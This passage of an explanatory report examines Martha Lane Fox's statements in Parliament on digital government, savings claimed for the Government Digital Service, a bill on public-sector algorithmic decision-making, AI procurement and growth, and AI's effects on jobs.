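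She was hardest on people in public life. She said a minister who didn't understand how technology affected her brief was as unacceptable as one who didn't understand her budget. Doteveryone had tried to help by matching a small group of MPs with digital mentors. In July she had called this "a huge success" but hadn't described any results.

#### A network and a "Geneva Convention"

Lane Fox proposed a formal network of public organisations that were already improving people's understanding of technology. She mentioned the Open University, which taught students to manage their online identities and separate fact from fiction, and Citizens Advice, which tracked the kinds of help people searched for. London had just appointed its first chief digital officer. The network would coordinate this work and might advise politicians and officials. She did not want a select committee "beavering away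 in a closed-off room".

She also welcomed ministers' plans for a digital charter setting out how companies and people should behave online. She thought that if the UK set out its own values, it might find common ground with other countries and create the basis of a "Geneva Convention for the web".

The network was a modest idea that the government could have tried, though she did not say who would run it or pay for it. The convention was much vaguer. The real Geneva Conventions are treaties that bind states in wartime, but she suggested no rules for her version and did not say how anyone would enforce them. Governments would also struggle to agree, since some want far more control over the internet than she does.

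Lane Fox wrote in Doteveryone's *House of Lords does digital* that the debate had 150 minutes and that some members were frustrated at having only three each. The minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, said he had ten minutes for about 50 minutes of material. He agreed that understanding mattered but said people needed skills first. He promised the charter, a consultation on internet safety and a new body on the ethics of using data. According to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Understanding* (2017), he did not mention her network, the convention or her warning about GDS, though he offered to write to members whose questions he had missed. The government published the charter in January 2018 and set up the ethics body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the same year.

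#### People still offline

Lane Fox had told the House that teaching people to understand technology must not replace the effort to get everyone online. The 9% who were offline in her figures would be almost five million adults. The pandemic made their position much worse, because work, school and medical appointments moved online within weeks.

*Beyond Digital*, a report her COVID-19 Committee published in April 2021, found that growing dependence on the internet risked worsening existing inequalities, because some people could not afford a connection or a suitable device and others lacked the skills to use one. The committee asked the government to develop a "hybrid strategy" for lives lived partly online and partly offline, and to consider a legal right to internet access. These proposals were more concrete than those she had made in 2017. They also put more responsibility on the state,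 because a better understanding of the internet does little for people who can't afford broadband.

### Did GDS save £4.1 billion?

In the 2017 debate Lane Fox cited GDS as proof that government could understand technology. She said it had saved £4.1 billion by not building expensive, complicated apps and by rescuing failing projects such as universal credit, the benefits system. But she said its work was "being dismantled" and departments were going back to working separately.

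She gave no source for the £4.1 billion. The closest match is in *Becoming the world's leading digital government* by Public Digital, a consultancy whose founders include GDS's first head, Mike Bracken. It credits GDS's reforms with saving over £4 billion in four years. A breakdown in GDS's *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015) suggests that totals of this size include savings made by other departments. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, gave a much lower figure for GDS itself in *Digital transformation in government* (2017), published less than six months before her speech.

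| Source | Savings | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane Fox, 2017 | £4.1 billion | GDS; she gave no period |
| Public Digital | Over £4 billion | GDS's reforms in its first four years |
| Government Digital Service | £3.56 billion | Digital savings across government, 2012–13 to 2014–15 |
| National Audit Office | £1.9 billion | Savings GDS reported from its own work, five years to April 2016 |

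GDS said that its own work produced just over £600 million of the £1.7 billion saved in 2014–15, and credited teams across government with the overall result. Lane Fox therefore probably attributed the whole government's savings to GDS.

She was closer to the truth about where the savings came from, which was mainly GDS's power to refuse or change departments' requests to spend money on technology. These controls accounted for £1.3 billion of the £1.9 billion. In 2014–15 they saved £391 million, while GDS's programme to redesign public services saved only £7.3 million that GDS had not counted elsewhere.

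Even the lower figure is uncertain. Auditors gave only "moderate assurance" for the 2015–16 savings, because GDS had calculated them from forecasts in business cases before the projects were complete. In 2013, the National Audit Office estimated that 41% of the savings from spending controls were likely to last. Its *The 2013-14 savings reported by the Efficiency and Reform Group* (2014) found weak internal processes behind GDS's claims and noted that officials had removed some poorly evidenced savings before publication.

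The 2017 audit also does not support the word "dismantled", at least on funding. GDS had received £455 million for four years and had expanded significantly. The auditors credited it with changing how government approached technology, but found that it had struggled to define its role as it grew. GDS had found that only 12 of the 22 redesigned services with enough data were worth more than they cost. In nearly two-thirds of these projects, a better website had not led to changes in the older systems behind it.

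Lane Fox had a stronger case about central authority over departments. Her 2010 review called for a central team that could direct departments, but by 2017 GDS was giving them more freedom. For example, GDS had built Verify as a single way for people to prove their identity online, but nine of the 12 services using it also offered another login chosen by the department. She saw this as a retreat to departmental silos. The auditors' explanation was that some people found Verify difficult to use and departments adopted it more slowly than GDS had expected.

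### Ministers, officials and data

Lane Fox returned to the competence of ministers in June 2020, when the government was preparing a national data strategy. She said that as digital champion she had found a "shocking lack of data literacy within government". She asked how Cabinet ministers, their special advisers and their officials would learn enough to understand the strategy, and whether a more senior "Minister for Data" should get departments to work together.

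The government already had a minister for media and data, John Whittingdale, but he was not in the Cabinet. In her reply, Baroness Barran agreed about data literacy and strong leadership but promised neither training for ministers nor a more senior post, according to Parallel Parliament.

Lane Fox gave a fuller account of the problem on 28 November 2024, in a debate on whether the civil service was becoming too political. She was by then advising the new Labour government on its digital centre. Her speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Service* (2024), set out three pressures on officials:

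- **Skills.** Normal recruitment and careers were not producing enough digital experts. When departments hired outsiders, people worried about the independence of the civil service, but when they didn't, critics said they were falling behind.
- **Speed.** Digital projects need quick decisions, while civil service procedures favour careful deliberation. Technical choices can also be policy choices, because the design of a system affects privacy and who is able to use it.
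- **AI and automation.** These were changing how officials worked and raising expectations of them. When digital projects failed, politicians had a stronger argument for taking direct control and bypassing normal processes.

The last point connects technical competence with political neutrality, because an official who can't explain why a system failed will struggle to resist a minister who wants to take over. The argument is plausible, though she gave no example of this happening.

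She proposed making digital skills part of every official's training instead of treating them as a separate specialism. She also wanted new forms of accountability, possibly including new kinds of parliamentary oversight, and more open, better-quality data so that the public could see how government made decisions. The training proposal is the easiest to act on. She asked for accountability rules that would allow rapid innovation while keeping "appropriate checks and balances", but she did not say which checks to give up for speed, which is the hard decision.

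When she returned to government, she was "somewhat dispirited" to find how little had changed since her earlier work there. She joked that some of the tools officials used might date from 1824.

### What has become of the digital centre

The government had announced the digital centre within days of the July 2024 election. It merged two other teams, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI, into GDS and moved all three from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government published a blueprint for the enlarged GDS in January 2025 and a digital strategy in January 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026).

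On 3 June 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* that the government had a vision but no clear plan to achieve it, and no overall measures of success. The public sector was spending more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, but the government's data on that spending was too poor for it to make informed decisions. The committee also wanted more people with digital skills in senior posts. It said that optimistic promises, such as a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings, were demoralising officials and damaging the government's credibility. Much of this agrees with what Lane Fox had said in 2024, but the warning about optimistic figures also applies to her own claim about GDS.

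Seven weeks later, before the government's two-month deadline to respond, the prime minister abolished DSIT. GDS moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), its third department in about two years. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention, Civil Service World reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026).

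The division of work still looks unclear. An interim staff chart published by UK Parliament puts the government's chief AI officer in GDS, at DCMS. The official profile of one of GDS's two directors general, *Emily Middleton* (2024), updated in October 2026, lists public sector AI adoption and civil servants' digital skills among her responsibilities. The Cabinet Office had said in July that it would lead on AI adoption. The two departments may have agreed how to share the work, but this is the kind of overlap that Lane Fox's 2010 review was meant to end.

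## What has she said about artificial intelligence?

Lane Fox has mostly spoken about whether Britain is ready for AI, including whether officials know how to buy it, whether small firms know how to use it, and whether British AI companies can grow. She backed a bill that would have made public bodies test and disclose the software they use to make decisions about people. Otherwise she has been wary of new rules. In her known Lords speeches, she does not discuss whether humans could lose control of AI.

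### From ethics teaching to generative AI

On 10 July 2017 Lane Fox asked ministers about teaching ethics in computer science degrees. In the security debate the same day she predicted "more and more machine learning, underpinning all our systems", according to Parallel Parliament. Teaching ethics might make some future engineers more careful, but it does nothing about the companies that employ them.

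She said much more on 30 June 2023, when the House debated a committee's report on digital fraud. The report was published in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and she thought the committee would have written quite differently about AI a few months later. She said fraudsters could now create "synthetic people" as well as fake messages. She agreed with the committee that AI could help to search data for signs of fraud, but wanted "boundaries and guardrails" around the newest tools and called the matter extremely urgent. She didn't say what the guardrails should be, and admitted she could not come up with a solution.

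She was more definite about small firms. She wanted more work to teach them to defend themselves, and said technology and telecoms companies should do more too. An insurance company in Doncaster had told her that someone was using its name to make calls, that it had no capacity to deal with this, and that local law enforcement had not helped. Her example supports the case for action by technology and telecoms companies better than the case for training, because training would not enable a small insurer to stop a stranger from using its name.

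### A bill on automated decisions

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced a private member's bill on public bodies' use of algorithms in September 2024. Lane Fox spoke at its second reading on 13 December, as recorded in Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). Clement-Jones told the House that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. The Home Office had agreed in 2020 to stop using another algorithm to sort visa applications, after campaigners challenged it as racially biased.

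The text, in UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, would have required public authorities in England and Wales to:

- complete an impact assessment before putting a system into use, with a check for bias and independent scrutiny of its accuracy, and then publish it
- publish a record of what the system does, why they are using it and how humans oversee it
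- state on a public register that software will make or help to make a decision, and give the people affected a personal explanation
- train their staff, and make sure that whoever takes the final decision has the authority and competence to challenge the system
- keep logs, normally for five years, that show whether officials followed the system's recommendations
- avoid any system that they could not properly assess because of its contract, its design or the supplier's intellectual property

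Ministers would also have had to make sure people could challenge decisions through an independent dispute service. The Bill covered software that only advises an official as well as software that decides alone. It exempted national security and simple calculations, such as working out how much tax someone owes.

#### Why not leave it to officials?

The government had used internal policy instead of an Act to make departments complete the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which they publish details of the algorithms they use. Lane Fox, who was advising on the government's digital centre, said that civil servants were "not keen on regulation when they feel that mandating is quite sufficient". Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, replying for the government, said that using policy made the standard easier to test and improve.

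Lane Fox had some sympathy with the officials but more with the Bill. She thought the House had to look at the risks now, because the government was making an "incredible push" towards AI-powered services while the technology underneath them was still complex and broken. She would accept the government's own data bill or some other mechanism in place of this Bill.

The evidence at the time supported her. Clement-Jones counted about nine published records since the standard began in 2022, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had listed more than 55 automated systems in the public sector by October 2023. But the mandate was starting to work, though very late. Departments added 14 records later that December and another 10 by early February 2025.

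A law would still have gone further. It would have bound councils and police forces, whereas Jones said the government only recommended the standard outside central government. It would also have covered more decisions than data protection law, which Jones cited as an existing safeguard. The protections she described, such as the right to human review, apply only when software makes a significant decision alone. They may not apply if an algorithm flags a claimant as suspicious and an official then investigates, which was the kind of case that had prompted the Bill.

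#### Procurement, Canada and skills

Her support came with three cautions, the first about procurement. She said that when she and others started the Government Digital Service, procurement was "priority number 5", and they barely got past the first. She thought the process was still opaque, officials lacked the skills to buy digital services well, and deals with suppliers were "far from ideal". The Bill's ban on systems that can't be checked would have helped with the secrecy, but it would have done less to help officials who don't know what to check.

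She also cautioned that similar rules in Canada had, as she understood it, been "very heavy and difficult" to put into practice, and she urged Clement-Jones and the government not to add to bureaucracy. He answered that his Bill was based on the Canadian scheme, which he called "perfectly practical", though neither of them gave any evidence.

Canada's rules took effect in April 2019 and apply to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. They cover about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Like the Bill, the rules cover software that only gives an official a score or a summary. They also cover pilots that affect real people, but not laboratory experiments.

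According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department starts by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about how it is reducing that risk. The answers set the system's impact level, which determines what else the department must do. The department must publish the results before the system goes live.

The official review under way when Lane Fox spoke does not show whether this was too much work for departments. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the scheme, wanted to "increase and verify" departments' compliance and proposed that a senior official sign a summary for each system before launch. Departments may have been falling short because the process was too demanding, or because nobody was checking.

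Canada's scheme is a directive from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, rather than an Act of Parliament, so it has more in common with the internal mandate British officials preferred than with the Bill. If it has been a burden, the likely cause is the amount of assessment it requires, and an internal British mandate could require just as much. Lane Fox's caution was therefore a good reason to keep the forms short, but not to avoid legislation.

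Finally, she cautioned that the civil service needed to increase its understanding of technology enormously, as she had argued in another debate two weeks earlier. The Bill would have provided training for staff who used particular systems, but she wanted technology skills to be central to civil service reform.

Jones agreed with her about skills, but did not respond on procurement or mention Canada. The minister had "reservations" about the Bill and said that legislation was not necessary "at this time". Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, supported its aims but worried that public bodies would have to reassess systems that changed daily. The Bill, however, required a new assessment only when a system's functions or scope changed.

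The Lords passed the Bill without amendment on 7 February 2025. It had its formal first reading in the Commons the same day and went no further, according to Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). It belonged to the 2024–26 session, and a private member's bill falls if it hasn't passed by the end of its session.

### British companies that do not grow

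During 2025 Lane Fox turned to the economics of AI. Her basic argument is that AI companies need scale because their systems improve as more people use them, which puts a company with a small market at a disadvantage. She made this argument most clearly in a February 2026 speech in Hansard's *Resetting the UK-EU Relationship (European Affairs Committee Report)* (2026).

On 23 January 2025 Lane Fox told the House of Lords that a "more creative, innovative and urgent" approach to government procurement could produce growth, especially for British firms that lost out to larger American ones. In the speech, which Parallel Parliament reprints, she did not say which rules should change.

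She spoke about AI in more detail on 13 June 2025, when the House debated a committee's report on why British AI and creative technology companies struggle to grow. She agreed that the UK could become an "incubator economy", where companies start but do not stay and expand. She thought this would also hurt businesses outside the technology sector, which would miss out on what those companies could have sold them. She said that only 2% of UK firms passed £1 million in turnover over three years.

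She wanted ministers to concentrate on three things:

- **Public purchasing.** The state spends about £400 billion a year on goods and services. She called this a tenth of the economy, though it is closer to a seventh. She wanted ambitious targets for the share going to growing British firms, and asked what redress a company would have if the new Procurement Act did not work for it.
- **Exports.** Only 10% of British businesses sold abroad, she said, and leaving the EU's digital single market had made it harder for technology companies to expand.
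- **Business culture.** She cited Bank of England research in which 77% of businesses would rather not grow than take on new finance.

Her evidence on purchasing was mostly anecdotal. A medical technology entrepreneur had complained to her the day before that the NHS had chosen an American company at a much higher price because it was already a supplier. She admitted she did not know the details. If the story is right, the problem was the existing supplier's unfair advantage, which a fairer competition would fix without a target for British firms. A target could make the NHS pay more where the foreign product is better or cheaper.

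The 77% figure is also hard to apply to AI because it covers businesses in general. Many of those may be content to stay small, while the founders she was worried about usually want to expand and can't find the money. Her surgeon was a better example, because he had raised £100 million for a robotics project after two meetings in Florida but had secured a commitment of £100,000 after 20 meetings in Britain.

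This speech is in some tension with her support for the Bill six months earlier. In June she described government contracts as "a hell of bureaucracy" for a growing company. The Bill would have added to that bureaucracy by requiring suppliers to disclose their test results and, on request, submit their systems to the government's AI Safety Institute. A large American company could handle the extra work more easily than a British start-up. In December she had said that procurement should encourage both innovation and safety, but she has not explained how to choose when they conflict.

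Jones, the minister, replied by letter on 24 June that the Procurement Act allowed a department to take a product from research through a prototype to full use within one procurement process (Jones, 2025). A new Commercial Innovation Hub would help departments use this freedom, and a central website already carried more than 1,000 notices from buyers who wanted to talk to suppliers early. Jones said it was too soon to judge the effects of the Act, which had been in force for four months. She did not answer the question about redress or take up the idea of targets.

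In February 2026 Lane Fox asked ministers to put "a serious technology negotiation" at the centre of relations with the EU, covering talent, data and regulation as well as security. She pointed out that British firms with European customers already had to follow European rules, so the UK could help shape those rules or adapt to them from outside. This is one of her few arguments for the UK to take part in writing AI rules, and it is based more on access to a market of 450 million people than on protecting people from harm.

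### AI and work in July 2026

She made her most detailed recent comments on AI to a House of Commons committee rather than in the Lords, in evidence given on 8 July 2026 and recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). She expected AI to affect every role but had "literally no idea" which jobs it would change most, and she distrusted anyone who claimed a clear view of the next three to five years. She thought an electrician who used AI would do better than one who didn't, so she wanted policy to give everyone access and training instead of trying to pick out vulnerable sectors.

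One MP asked whether existing regulation could deal with software that filters job applicants, hands out tasks and sets pay. Lane Fox said she was surprised that the Online Safety Act was arguably the only substantive regulation of a new wave of technology in 30 years. This overlooks data protection law, which covers automated decisions and which she had debated at length in 2017. She did not know what future regulation should look like, but she imagined a small business owner on her shoulder saying, "don't make us do more stuff", and wanted the government to make better use of existing rules first.

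Lane Fox wanted companies to be open about how they used algorithms and where people's data went. When asked whether transparency was an absolute baseline, she called it "entry level".

Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, agreed that transparency was a minimum but also wanted new legislation. He argued that the law had to set minimum standards, because competitors who used software to squeeze their workers would undercut good employers who raised standards on their own. The TUC had drafted a model bill, and he wanted a ban on algorithms that offer gig workers different pay for the same job. Many employment rights do not cover gig workers because they are not legally employees.

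Cantwell-Corn has the stronger case on gig work, because better enforcement of existing rules does not help people those rules leave out. Lane Fox's worry about small firms is reasonable, but Parliament could exempt them or give them lighter duties. Her demand for transparency may also need a new law, since companies that benefit from secrecy are unlikely to give it up voluntarily, and she did not say how she would make them do so.

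She said that recent employment law "was not designed for an AI-first world". She did not propose rewriting the law, but wanted the government to ask whether each of its programmes suited such a world. She suggested, for example, that jobcentre staff could sit with claimants and use AI tools together to write a CV. She thought the government should lead this work, and that its current efforts were not coordinated, urgent or large enough.

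Five days later, in the Lords, she asked how the government was developing young people's critical thinking, judgement, creativity and curiosity, which she said employers were not finding. The minister agreed that these mattered and mentioned management courses, advice to schools and a new future of work unit (Hansard, *Employment*, 2026). In the same session, another member asked for compulsory impact assessments of recruitment algorithms, similar to those in the 2024 Bill but for private employers. The minister offered only to consider whether existing guidance needed updating.

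#### The London taskforce

Lane Fox asked that question as chair of the London AI and Jobs Taskforce, which published its conclusions on 21 July. Cantwell-Corn was also a member. In *Summary of evidence considered by the Mayor’s AI and Jobs Taskforce* (2026), the Greater London Authority's economists at GLA Economics estimated that 46% of London's workers, about 2.4 million people, were in occupations where generative AI could automate a significant share of tasks. Around 600,000 people had both higher exposure and less capacity to adapt. They were mostly in lower-paid clerical and administrative jobs, and disproportionately women.

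The economists found no sign yet of widespread job losses. Lane Fox warned of a "quieter drift" towards fewer entry-level roles and weaker career ladders, but the evidence on hiring was mixed. A survey of employers found that entry-level recruitment was broadly stable, with no clear link between using AI and hiring fewer juniors. Her concern about career ladders may still be justified, because junior employees can keep their jobs but lose the routine tasks that used to teach them the work.

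The taskforce made three main recommendations, all of which Sadiq Khan accepted, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026):

- a system to combine official data with information from employers and spot changes in the labour market early
- a partnership in which employers, workers and educators redesign jobs together
- a "Future Ready Guarantee" to help young Londoners develop human skills and find new routes into work

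Khan announced £18 million for careers support and training, on top of £12 million for small and medium-sized businesses the month before. None of the three main recommendations would regulate how employers use AI. Employment law and regulation were largely outside the taskforce's remit or London's powers, so their absence is weak evidence of what Lane Fox would want from national government.

### Advanced AI and the state of the law

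Other peers have spent more time than Lane Fox on the possibility that AI could become too powerful to control. On 24 July 2023 Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher and engineer, opened a debate on advanced AI and asked the House to take even existential risks seriously (Hansard (2023)). Lane Fox is not known to have spoken in that debate.

When the Lords discussed superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans, on 8 January 2026, Lane Fox spoke only in a separate debate on language learning, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity and wanted the government to prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Kidron was also worried about control, but put more weight on the state's dependence on foreign technology that it could not inspect or stop using, which is closer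 to Lane Fox's concerns about procurement.

She may have spoken on 16 July 2026, when members questioned a minister about AI legislation, but the transcript in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) omits speakers' names. Most questioners were clearly other people, though one who asked about transparency over training data is hard to identify. She has no known contribution on AI in the House since then.

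None of her known speeches discusses loss of control, superintelligence or human extinction. Her silence doesn't show whether she thinks these risks are remote or prefers to leave them to others and speak about business and public services, which she knows well.

The UK still had no general AI law in July 2026. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by January, and several peers complained about the delay. The minister said on 16 July that the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, which leaves most of the work to existing regulators. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests advanced models but cannot compel companies to cooperate. The government was also preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, which the minister presented as a way to help the UK benefit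 from AI.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations more freedom to let software make significant decisions alone, subject to safeguards. Public bodies still have no general legal duty to publish the kind of impact assessment Lane Fox supported in 2024.
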